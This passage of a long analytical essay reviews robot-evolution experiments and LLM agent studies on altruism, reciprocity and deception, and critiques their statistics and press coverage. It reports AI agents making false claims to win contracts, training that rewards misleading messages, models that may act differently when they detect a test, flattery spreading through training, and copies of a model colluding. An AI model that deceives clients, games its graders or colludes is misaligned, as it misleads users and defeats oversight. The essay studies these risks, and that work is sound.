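The percentages and their standard deviations imply only six trials per model and prompt. GPT-4o's attacks therefore fell from five to one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract reports attack rates above 80 per cent for "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

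Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o attacked less when the scenario was described as a "game" because its attacks otherwise reflected a genuine survival instinct. The result fits at least as well with a simpler explanation, that the model produces whatever behaviour suits the kind of story the prompt resembles. The prompt contained no instruction to survive, but it included the rule that agents die without energy and listed sharing and killing among the available actions. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

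Nothing in this test selected for attacking or sharing. Agents reproduced in the longer simulations, but the paper describes no inherited differences between them for natural selection to act on. The attack rates measure how the models responded to a situation, whereas the robots' food sharing rose or fell over 500 generations because of its effect on fitness.

Comparing the same agents in different environments is more informative, because their training text alone cannot explain a difference in behaviour. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of actions under moderate pressure when agents could die. The attacks disappeared when every agent survived but only some reproduced. The paper still describes the training data as a kind of "genetic memory" of human strategy, because the agents received no examples or instructions on how to behave.

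In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents scored high on altruism in most conditions, but when they could not perceive the objects that others had made, their altruism score fell to 0.31 and their aggression score was 0.12, the highest in any condition. They were also more aggressive when food was abundant than in most other conditions, and sometimes used deception. In *The Energy Society* (2026), where generating text consumed the resource that kept agents running, some agents gave others self-serving recommendations when they had to compete.

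Language-model agents have also helped their kin. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents with a morality directed at relatives gathered food and, as they neared the maximum age of 20, passed all their remaining health points to their descendants. The paper calls this a computational instance of Hamilton's rule. But an agent about to die loses almost nothing by giving its health points away, so the rule is satisfied at almost any relatedness above zero. The robots' food-sharing experiment was a much stricter test because it varied both what the giver lost and the relatedness, and showed where sharing stopped.

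### Donations across generations

Selection does play a part in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Vallinder and Hughes used the donor game, a standard model of indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others.

Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. In each round, half of them could give any part of their resources to a partner, who received twice the amount. No two agents met more than once, so no agent could repay a donor directly. A donor could see what share its partner had given in the previous round, what share that partner's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

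After the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents received the survivors' strategies and scores, and modified this advice to write their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs each for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which have all since been superseded.

Donations rose over the generations among the Claude agents in three of the five runs. In those runs, first-generation agents gave an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of their resources, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that donations rise only when initial generosity is above some threshold. This is a reasonable guess, but five runs are too few to establish it. The average wealth of the GPT-4o agents fell in all five runs, and the Gemini agents made some gains but later lost them.

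In another version, agents could spend some of their own resources to reduce a partner's by twice that amount. More of the Claude runs then showed a substantial rise, although Claude agents used this punishment in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14.29 per cent and became much poorer.

André and Nolfi's robots never evolved to help those that had helped them, because no small set of mutations turned a selfish robot into a reciprocating one. A language model avoids this obstacle because it can reciprocate from the start. In the first generation, one Claude agent wrote that it would base its donations on what its partner and the partner's earlier partners had given. Selection only had to preserve and refine reciprocity.

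The prompt also contributed a good deal. In it, the researchers told the agents that their goal was to end with as many units as possible and that the best half would survive. They did not tell the agents to be generous, but they described each partner's past donations in detail, and a model trained on human text has learned from many examples of what people do with such information.

It is also unclear whether selection caused the rise in donations at all. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had received, while GPT-4o's new agents were often less generous. Donations could therefore have changed even if the survivors had been chosen at random, because each model tended to rewrite strategies in one direction. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule this out.

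*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used no rewriting. Four newer models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash) wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and software turned these into fixed programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. Selection then acted on 12 agents, each with one of these attitudes. At each step, more successful agents were more likely to be copied, and the copy replaced another agent, until only one attitude remained.

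If selection had no effect, a population of four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents would become entirely aggressive in about 33 per cent of runs. Across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, this happened in only 2 to 27 per cent of runs. Aggressive strategies mostly lost because they did badly against each other, while cooperative and neutral ones earned nearly the full reward for cooperating.

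This advantage was fragile. When the software reversed 10 per cent of all moves at random, the aggressive attitude took over in 14 to 40 per cent of runs. With the same random reversals and eight of the 12 agents starting with the aggressive attitude, it took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, compared with the 67 per cent expected by chance.

The experiment isolates selection well and shows which attitudes survive, but it doesn't show where they come from, because Zúñiga Bolívar had asked for aggressive and cooperative strategies in the prompt. The one-gene model of the stag hunt similarly began with a perfect stag hunter.

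The result may also depend on group size and on how strategies spread. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 2,000 generations of users who choose and prompt AI assistants and imitate more successful users. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, the study found that newer models led to *worse* outcomes for the group, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

### False claims in competition

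Language models can deceive through false statements, which are easier to recognise than a robot's misleading light signals because they can be compared with the facts. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each of two bidders had information about its own abilities, costs and limitations, but the client received only the bidders' statements. GPT-4o acted as both the client and an auditor that had access to the facts and counted false claims.

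After a bidding session, each agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers call this evolution, although no agents competed to leave descendants and each agent revised its instructions only once. One revision cannot show that deception is "evolutionarily stable", as they describe it, because a stable strategy has to withstand alternatives over many generations.

Most of the deception preceded any revision. When the prompt did not mention deception, the six models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 Max, made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before revision and in 90 to 98 per cent afterwards. The share of an agent's turns that contained a false claim rose more clearly. For GPT-5, for example, it rose from 64 to 78 per cent, and the share of contracts GPT-5 won rose from 6 to 48 per cent.

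The title's claim that "deception wins" is stronger than the results. When the researchers steered the agents' reflection towards honesty, Gemini won every contract, compared with at most 46 per cent when reflection was unguided. After the honest guidance, false claims appeared in about 40 per cent of its turns, about half the share without it, though the total number of false claims per session was higher. For some models, however, guidance towards deception carried over better to new scenarios. Qwen won all of them after that guidance and 67 per cent after guidance towards honesty.

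The prompt could encourage lying without mentioning it, because it gave an agent limited abilities and the sole aim of being chosen by a client who could not check its claims. All the agents competed, whichever guidance they received, so the experiment cannot show how many false claims they would have made without a rival.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed the models themselves. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. A model wrote two messages from each source text, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different readers, said which one each reader preferred. They then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' reasons.

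This is closer to selection than the bidding experiment was, because whatever the audience preferred became more common in the model's later output. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful, so a rise in false statements went against it. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading content, with the following results.

| Messages | Model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training on winners | Flagged after training on winners and reasons |
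|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Election messages | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Election messages | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The abstract reports a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, but omits the 28.9 per cent fall in Llama's rate on the same task. Some of the relative increases also involve few messages. The researchers tested 1,024 products, so Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased from about nine to about 15 after training on winners.

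El and Zou conclude that there is a trade-off between competitive success and honesty, and in most of their comparisons success rose as honesty fell. The exceptions suggest a looser connection. Qwen made more misleading claims in its pitches after training on winners, but these pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.08 per cent of the time. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

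Comparing the trained models with untrained ones cannot separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of the training itself. A useful control would be a model trained on messages picked at random from each pair. If its messages also became less accurate, some of the decline would be due to the training itself rather than the audience's preferences. El and Zou did check that the simulated audience was a fair guide to human tastes in one case, where people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

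In both experiments, the models had already learned from human writing how to sell a product or exaggerate an achievement, so training on an audience's choices could make such language more frequent without creating it from scratch. The Lausanne robots had no words or examples to draw on.

### Selection that the agents know nothing about

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) provides the best control for these problems. In the experiment, populations of 20 agents answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before each question. The experiment did not measure deception or sharing.

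Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer. The other market had no fines, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using rewritten versions of the five most profitable survivors' prompts.

Nobody told the agents, or the model that rewrote the prompts, about payments, fines or bankruptcy. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not work out a strategy for surviving in the market, just as a robot with 30 weights could not plan to hide its food.

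The researchers ran each market ten times, for 25 rounds each time. They also ran a neutral version with no payments, in which the software replaced two random agents per round with rewritten copies of other random agents.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
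| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Average agents initially lost units at almost the same rate in both markets. In the market with fines, an agent with 37 per cent of its answers correct lost 215 units per round (100 − 0.63 × 500). In the market with token charges, an agent that used 309 tokens per answer lost 209. Either loss would bankrupt an agent in about five rounds. Different kinds of prompts kept agents in business in the two markets. Surviving prompts in the market with fines asked for step-by-step work and double-checking, while one in the market with token charges included the line "Silence is mandatory".

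Accuracy collapsed in the second market although no rule penalised correct answers. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and were more often right, and token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. Selection against long answers therefore removed the accurate ones too. A client who paid for the remaining answers would get confidently stated but mostly wrong numbers. This is not functional deception, because the wrong answers spread as a side effect of brevity and not by misleading anyone.

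Such a control matters because accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent in the neutral version, without any selection. The rise apparently came from Claude's tendency to add instructions to work carefully when it rewrote a prompt. With ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the rise in the market with fines. Selection also affected accuracy, which ended significantly higher with fines and significantly lower with token charges than in the neutral version.

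Running the donor game with survivors picked at random would similarly show how much of the Claude agents' growing generosity was due to selection. The same method could test for deception. Agents could describe their abilities to a client without being told that the client's choice determined which of them survived. If false claims became more common than under random replacement, and the client lost by believing them, selection would have favoured deception in agents that did not know they were competing.

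## What was built in, what evolved, and what ran on real robots

The Lausanne robots had no human writing to imitate, but the researchers gave each one a lamp and a camera that could detect other robots' lamps, and put them in an arena with too little room around the food for all of them. Whether we can say that concealment or altruism "emerged" depends on how much of it the researchers had already designed in.

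### What the researchers supplied

In *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, Winfield (2024) lists choices that anyone who evolves robots should report, including population size, the number of generations, how the genome translates into a robot, whether the brain or the body evolves, what the score rewards, and how selection works. The robot's sensors and surroundings matter just as much, as the table shows.

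| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | What evolution could change | Where evolution took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling near food and poison | A lamp that other robots could see; points for food and poison; room at the food for 8 of 10 robots (later 6 of 8); the make-up of groups | When to light the lamp; how to respond to light; how to search | Simulated robots |
| Food sharing | An output for sharing or keeping food; the values of b and c; the make-up of groups | How to find and push food; whether to share it | Simulated robots |
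| Restraint (mEDEA) | An output for how much to eat; how fast food grew back; how far genomes could travel | How much to eat; where to go, and so which agents to meet | Simulated robots |
| Stag hunt | The rewards; stags that took two hunters; a camera that could tell hunters from prey | Which prey to approach; whether to follow a partner | Simulated robots |
| Self-destruction and donation (Avida) | Instructions for dying or donating; what these did, and to which neighbours | Whether and how often to execute them | Programs without bodies |

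The choice of light as the signal may have affected the results. Mitri explains that the group used light because the robots' hardware could produce it, not because of a special interest in visual signals. A robot that emitted chemical signals would also perceive its own, and could use them to mark its path or to stay where it had found food. Marking food might then benefit the marker even when it was competing with strangers.

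Having a single patch of food also mattered, because the biggest crowd was then always the best guide to it. Mitri expects that with several patches, robots would evolve to head for medium-sized crowds, which indicate patches that still have room.

### What "emerged without explicit design" can mean

We can reasonably say that a behaviour emerged without explicit design if nobody wrote the rule that produces it, the score did not reward it directly, and the same controller could have evolved to do the opposite. Hiding food meets all three conditions. The weights controlling the lamp began as random numbers, and lighting it neither added nor subtracted points. Clones with the same bodies, arena and scoring evolved to reveal the food instead.

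In their 2009 paper on hidden food, Mitri and colleagues write that evolving robots allow an "unbiased investigation" of what drives the evolution of signals. This is true in that they did not decide when the lamps should light up, but they did create the incentive to hide the food by limiting the room around it. If there had been room for all ten robots, a robot would have lost little by revealing the food, and concealment might have evolved weakly or not at all.

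Food sharing involved more design, because the robots had a built-in output for it. Even robots with random genomes shared food about half of the time, so evolution only had to make sharing more or less frequent. The Avida programs also had built-in instructions for helping others.

The robots that circled in the stag hunt had less built in. They had only two outputs, both for their wheels, and none for following a partner, and the score did not reward staying together. Quinn's robots had even less built in, with no device for signalling.

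### Why simulate bodies at all

A simpler model could have left out the arena and the cameras, but robots get in each other's way, and researchers may not foresee the effects. Mitri writes that the group included many physical details in the simulation to copy the robots precisely, not because anyone expected the details to affect signalling. Yet these details produced the accidental cue that began the evolution of concealment.

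In their review of robot models, Mitri and colleagues describe a computer model of how cockroaches gather. Although it was based on measurements of the insects, the model produced larger groups than real cockroaches form. Physical robots came closer to the insects' behaviour. The agents in the computer model could not block one another from view, so each perceived more of its neighbours than a robot or a cockroach would, and this made the groups larger and more stable.

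In another experiment in the review, ant-like robots collected objects less efficiently in large groups because they collided and got in one another's way. Such interference might explain why output per worker falls as colonies grow in many species of social insects.

These examples are good reasons to model bodies, but not necessarily to build them. Once researchers know that robots block each other's view, they can simulate this, as the Lausanne group did. Physical robots are most useful for discovering which details a simulation has left out.

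A realistic body can also mislead, because a result may depend on a quirk of the robot that no animal shares. For example, robots shaped like newborn rats huddled much as the pups do, even though the robots moved at random and biologists had thought that pups were instinctively attracted to one another. The pups may also move at random and be held together by friction and body shape, but the robot experiment alone cannot establish this. Mitri and colleagues recommend identifying the cause of such a behaviour and comparing it with data from animals.

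Researchers have not always applied what they learned from robots to animals. In the thesis, Mitri classified as exploratory about 72 per cent of the studies that used physical or simulated robots to investigate collective behaviour. Only about 24 per cent of the exploratory studies produced a new hypothesis that biologists could test.

### What the physical robots showed

In both the lamp and the food-sharing experiments, the robots evolved in simulation. The Lausanne group estimated that evolution would take almost two years with physical robots, compared with less than a week in simulation. This estimate allows twice the actual length of the trials but covers only one run of one treatment. Twenty runs, the number the researchers did in simulation, would have taken about 38 years with physical robots in a single arena.

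Floreano and colleagues report in one sentence that an evolved genome worked in physical robots as it had in simulation, and refer readers to a film. Mitri's thesis has almost the same sentence. Neither account gives the physical robots' scores, the number of trials, or the breeding scheme that produced the genome.

This is good evidence that the controller did not depend on a physically impossible feature of the simulator, but weaker evidence for the finer results. Researchers would have needed many trials with many groups of physical robots to detect the small drop in score that working lamps caused among competing, unrelated robots. They could more easily have measured how often the physical robots lit their lamps at the food and how often they approached a lit lamp.

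Testing a finished controller also shows little about how it would have evolved on real robots. Real cameras and tracks vary between robots, so some of the highest scores would have gone to robots with better hardware rather than better genomes. That would have made selection less precise, and small genetic advantages might have had less effect.

For the test of Hamilton's rule, Waibel and colleagues cite earlier work in which physical robots behaved much like simulated ones. MIT Technology Review (2011) describes a more thorough procedure, reporting that Floreano told ScienceNow the team had periodically compared the simulated robots with physical ones and found that they matched. Such comparisons can show whether a real robot can find food and push it to the wall. They show little about altruism, because sharing was an output that determined which robots the software credited with points.

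Even specialists have made mistakes about which experiments used physical robots. In a table, Winfield lists the medium of the 2009 experiment on team composition as "ten physical robots", but Waibel, Keller and Floreano evolved their teams in simulation. He also credits that experiment with confirming Hamilton's rule quantitatively, which was the aim of the 2011 food-sharing experiment.

### Evolution on the robots themselves

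Bredeche and colleagues explain that embodied evolution avoids the reality gap because controllers keep evolving where the robots work and can adapt to conditions nobody modelled. Researchers have run mEDEA this way on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, but the experiments on restraint used simulated agents.

Researchers have less control over robots that evolve as they work. In a simulation, they can return every agent to the same starting position before testing a new genome. They usually can't do this with these robots, so a good genome may fail because its robot began in a bad spot. Relatedness is also harder to control, because it depends on which robots meet and exchange genomes.

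Physical evolution can also be very slow. Winfield describes how John Long and colleagues evolved the tails of swimming robots called Tadros to study why early vertebrates developed backbones. In each generation, three robots competed to reach a light in a water tank and circle it closely. The researchers made each new generation's artificial backbones by hand from gelatine and flexible glue. They tested 30 robots over ten generations, whereas each run of the 2007 lamp experiment tested 500,000 simulated robots. With so few robots per generation, chance can easily outweigh selection.

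### Repetition by other teams

Each Lausanne treatment had 20 or 30 replicates, so the main results are unlikely to be due to luck. But all the replicates of an experiment used the same software, so they could share the same error, which only a separately built version can rule out.

In the lamp experiments of 2007, 2009 and 2010, unrelated, competing robots all evolved to light up less at the food. This consistency is encouraging, but the three studies came from one group and used the same kind of robot. Another team could test the result by building its own simulator and checking whether robots still evolve attraction to light first and concealment afterward.

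Independent evidence is stronger for the broader finding that clones evolve to help and competing strangers do not. Before their experiments on reciprocity, André and Nolfi evolved robots that could free a stuck partner but had no memory of the partner's past behaviour. They paired each robot either with its own clone or with a random member of a population of 100, and ran each version ten times for 500 generations. Helping became common among clones and stayed rare among strangers in all ten runs.

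The unrelated robots helped their partners less often than they would have by accident. When the researchers made the partner invisible, so that a robot could help it only by chance, help became more frequent. Robots that could see their partners had evolved to avoid helping them, probably because approaching them risked a collision.

This is not an exact replication, because the robots had a different task and lost time rather than food by helping. The team was also not entirely separate from the Lausanne group, as Nolfi had published with Floreano in the 1990s and refereed Mitri's thesis. Still, the same contrast between clones and strangers appeared with different robots and a different kind of help, so it probably does not depend on a peculiarity of the Lausanne design. The experiment with quorum-sensing bacteria, which signalled less at low relatedness, also supports this.

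### Lying robots in the press

Floreano and colleagues used the word "deceptive" in the abstract of their 2007 paper, so the idea did not originate with journalists. But many news reports added intentions and events that were not part of the experiments. *Evolving Robotspeak* (Zimmer, 2007) introduced the work with the words "Loyalty, teamwork, cruel deception".

In the paper, groups of clones never met outsiders, and robots lit their lamps mostly away from the food only in groups whose members were all unrelated. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) mistakenly describes clans that signalled food to their own members and lured outsiders away from it.

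Abrams's *Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie* adds "cheater" robots that told others the poison was food, and "veritable heroes" that signalled danger and died to save others. In the experiments, the competing robots lit their lamps in most places away from the food, not just at the poison. Robots at the poison lost points but did not die, and lighting the lamp there did not lower their score. Floreano encouraged the comparison with heroes by mentioning animals that get eaten after warning others, and said, "I never expected to see this in robots."

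The first genomes were random, but Popular Science (2009) reported that the researchers had programmed the first generation to light up at the food, which would make the robots' later darkness a departure from their programming. Mitri and colleagues explained the robots' aversion to blue light by saying that the light had become so uninformative that unusual responses to it did little harm. The article instead presented the aversion as a way of looking for liars.

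Some of the more accurate reports still gave the impression that the robots had evolved in a real arena. Yong explained the genomes and the scoring well, but described ten robots "prowling around a small arena" in a Swiss laboratory and never mentioned the simulation. Strickland (2009), in *To Win the Evolutionary Race, Robots Learn to Deceive*, called them "greedy deception-bots" and didn't mention the simulation either. The word "learn" in several headlines was also wrong, because a robot's weights never changed during its lifetime.

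In the food-sharing experiment, Waibel and colleagues mixed clones with strangers, which they point out differs from most animal groups. Scientific American made the groups sound more like families when it wrote that the researchers had tested the digital equivalent of siblings and cousins. The article also refers to 500 generations of eight robots, but each population had 1,600 robots in groups of eight.

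The researchers made some of the boldest claims. Floreano said they could now evolve cooperation "in any type of robot" in *Robots learn to share, validating Hamilton's rule* (2011), a press release from the journal's publisher. The experiment had tested one kind of simulated robot on one task.

Mitri was more careful. The thesis chapter based on the 2007 paper keeps most of its wording but replaces "deceptive signaling" with "communication that decreases performance of receivers". The new phrase is much closer to what the group measured, which was a lower average score, not the effect of any particular signal. In *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution*, one of the few news reports to mention the simulation, Mitri said, "We do not claim that our robots are the same as any animals", and offered the results as suggestions for what biologists might test next.

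## How far the results carry over to advanced AI systems

In the robot experiments, unrelated robots that competed evolved to hide food, while clones helped each other. Advanced AI systems that compete might likewise come to deceive people, and copies of one system might help each other. This follows only if something like natural selection acts on AI systems and favours selfish or deceptive behaviour in their circumstances. Today's systems also get most of their behaviour from training, in which software adjusts a single network, so the comparison holds only if training is similar enough to breeding.

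### The case that selection will shape AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues independently of the robot experiments that natural selection will act on AI systems and make the most influential ones selfish. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects all three to hold because companies will use many different AI agents, build new ones from old ones, and imitate whichever do best.

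Agents with weaker constraints should then spread. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so on average it earns less for its owner. Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. Biologists also define deception and altruism by their effects.

Hendrycks also doubts that developers can remove deception by testing for it. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that lowered their emissions only during official tests. An AI agent that behaved well only during tests would also pass, so testing would remove only the deceptive agents it detected.

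The robot experiments give this argument mixed support. Selection alone does not make agents selfish, since Lewontin's conditions held in all four treatments of the 2007 lamp experiment, but robots hid their food only in the treatment where unrelated robots competed as individuals.

Hendrycks accepts that kin selection can produce altruism, but expects it to benefit other AIs and not people, because AIs are much more like one another than like us. He reverses Hamilton's rule, stating that kin selection happens when the ratio of cost to benefit is greater than relatedness, when the rule requires relatedness to be greater than that ratio. The error does not affect his conclusion, since the correct rule also predicts no altruism between an AI and a person who share no inherited information.

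But AIs can be good for people without being altruistic. If customers prefer a model that serves them well, the developer runs more copies of it and bases its successors on it. Helping people then raises the model's own fitness, so it is a form of mutualism, which doesn't require relatedness. Hendrycks lists usefulness among the traits likely to spread, but he also lists merely appearing useful, which works just as well where customers can't check what they are getting. He also expects cooperation based on mutual benefit to end once people have little left to offer.

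Hammond and colleagues are more cautious in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They compare gradient descent, the standard training method, to the development of a single organism. They think evolution is closer to what happens after training, when developers, customers and regulators decide which models to use, copy or ban.

They think competition could favour deception and spite if developers select agents for doing better than others, because one agent's loss is then another's gain. The lamp experiments hardly tested this, because harming a rival barely improved a robot's own rank. Two AI agents bidding for the same contract compete far more directly. Hammond and colleagues say it is still largely unknown whether rewarding relative performance makes agents more prone to conflict.

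### Breeding with a purpose

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed from above. A version of their argument published on the website Human Progress compares AI development to the domestication of animals. Markets weed out unsuccessful AI systems, but people do the choosing, much as breeders choose which animals to keep. Breeders have often preferred docile animals to aggressive ones.

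The two sides agree about what blind selection does, but they dispute how much control developers have and will keep. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry describes blind selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in living things. In an earlier essay, Boudry (2025) argued that the danger of a superintelligent machine depends on whether it evolved through natural selection.

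The Lausanne robots are a difficult case for the domestication argument because researchers controlled their breeding too. Competing robots still hid their food, because the researchers did not include lamp use in the score. A breeder can easily produce an unwanted trait if it helps animals do well at whatever the breeder measures.

On the other hand, the researchers were not trying to prevent concealment. Their software recorded every lamp at every time step, so they could have deducted points when a robot at the food had its lamp off. With a large enough deduction, the robots would probably have kept their lamps on. AI developers can similarly penalize false statements that are easy to check. But when a grader can judge only how convincing an answer looks, training meant to select for honesty may select for convincing answers instead.

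The comparison with domestication also depends on people controlling reproduction, so it would stop applying to an AI system that could copy itself to other computers without permission.

### Thirty weights and many billions

Even if selection acts on AI systems, they differ from the robots in ways that could change what it favours. Each robot in the 2007 experiment had 30 weights, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion.

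The abilities those extra weights make possible matter more than their number. A robot could not represent what another robot believed, or distinguish a test from any other trial, so the experimenters could learn how it would behave in the arena by observing it there. A language model can estimate what its reader knows, and it can behave differently when a situation looks like a test. It can deceive in ways that could never have evolved in the robots, and the robot results cannot be used to predict how often it will do so.

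The robots also evolved on only one task. They hid food using a few weights that linked a patch of grey paper to a lamp, and there is no reason to think they would hide anything else. A language model does thousands of different tasks, so what it learns in one may affect how it behaves in another.

The starting points also differ. The robots began with random genomes, so selection could favor either openness or concealment from the first generation. A language model begins with what it has learned from human writing, which limits how later training can change it.

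*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows the limit in a problem with two tools, a key that usually works and a hammer that may be the better choice after the key has failed. The researchers took models that had learned from text how often to switch tools and trained them further with reinforcement learning. On new problems, this closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible strategy.

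When a model hardly ever tried the hammer, however, training kept rewarding the key and reduced the already small probability of trying the hammer by between a quarter and a half. In the robots, mutation kept restoring behaviour that selection had almost eliminated, such as lighting a lamp at the food. Reinforcement learning has no such source of new behaviour, so it can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally.

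A model that never tried to deceive its grader could not be rewarded for doing so. But human writing contains so many lies and tricks that a model trained on it will probably try one sooner or later. In the runs where models learned to switch tools, they learned it as a general rule and applied it even in situations where they had almost never tried the hammer. Deception that was rewarded in one task might spread to others in the same way.

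### Selecting genomes and training one model

The robots were bred by choosing among many genomes. In reinforcement learning, a single network typically generates several answers to each question, and a grader scores them. The software then adjusts that network's weights to make answers like the best ones more likely, without selecting or breeding networks.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that one equation nevertheless describes both processes. They treat every possible pair of question and answer as a member of a population. If an update multiplies a pair's probability by ω, and s is how strongly the pair shows some trait, then the average level of the trait, T, changes by

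ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive if answers that show the trait tend to become more likely. The second term is the average change in how strongly each answer shows the trait, weighted by ω. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, since a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model writes it. Biologists call this the Price equation, after George Price, who published it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait.

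Suppose one answer in five flatters the user, and a training update makes flattering answers 1.2 times as likely on average and all others 0.95 times as likely. The share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 24%. This happens even if the grader does not check for flattery, as long as flattering answers happened to score better for some other reason.

The researchers tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. Only correct answers earned a reward. The hints were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely tracked this change.

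Soubki and colleagues call such traits hitchhikers because training spreads them without rewarding them directly. The name fits this example only loosely, because copying a hint that is usually right helps earn the reward, and the habit spread partly for that reason. The equation's accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers calculated ω by comparing the model before and after each update. Like the regression version of Hamilton's rule, the equation describes a change that has already happened.

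The Price equation justifies talking about selection during training, but it doesn't justify applying kin selection theory. A model's answers to separate arithmetic questions can't help or exploit one another, so relatedness is irrelevant there. When several copies of a model interact, the result depends on how the software assigns rewards.

### Why copies need not cooperate

Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a small number of similar models. Agents that meet may therefore often be copies of each other. The illustrative calculation below shows why such copies may not cooperate, even though the robot clones did.

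Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

If the agents evolve in groups of clones, cooperators meet only cooperators and get 3 points each, while defectors meet only defectors and get 1. Selection therefore makes cooperation more common.

Now suppose the players are two copies of one learning network. Both cooperate with the same probability, p, and each learns from its own reward. The software estimates which action brings the higher reward while treating the partner's action as fixed. Defecting always does, with a reward of 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each update therefore lowers p, and because the copies share weights, p falls for both.

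The average reward per copy is 1 + 3p − p², where p is each copy's probability of cooperating. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the average drops from 2.25 to 2.04, and it reaches 1 when both copies always defect. Both copies end up with less reward even though every update favours the action that had the higher reward.

If the software instead gives each copy the sum of the two rewards, cooperating pays better at every value of p, and cooperation rises.

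| What the software compares | Points for cooperating | Points for defecting | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of different clone groups | 3 | 1 | Rises |
| Actions of one copy, by its own reward | 3p | 1 + 4p | Falls |
| Actions of one copy, by the team's reward | 5 + p | 2 + 3p | Rises |

The learning copies are as similar to each other as the clones are. But a mutation in a clone group changes every member before the software compares scores, so the comparison includes the effect of all of them behaving differently. An update based on one copy's own reward leaves out that effect, even though the update will change the copy's partner too.

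Both processes can act on the same AI system. A developer might train several versions of a model, each on its own reward, then release the version whose copies earn the most reward when they work together. Training would push towards defection, while choosing between versions would push towards cooperation. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that language models might recognise a partner as a copy and reason that it will probably do whatever they do.

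Cooperation between copies would not always be good for people. The clones in the lamp experiment shared information in an arena with nobody else in it. If one copy of a model negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, their clients may not want them to help each other. Hammond and colleagues ask whether agents with similar training data will find it easier to cooperate, and add that such agents may also find it easier to collude.

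### What training has favoured in real models

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) directly measured how reinforcement learning changed a large model, OpenAI's o3, at several stages of a training run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or what its grader would reward. The two are hard to tell apart because a good grader rewards what the developers intended.

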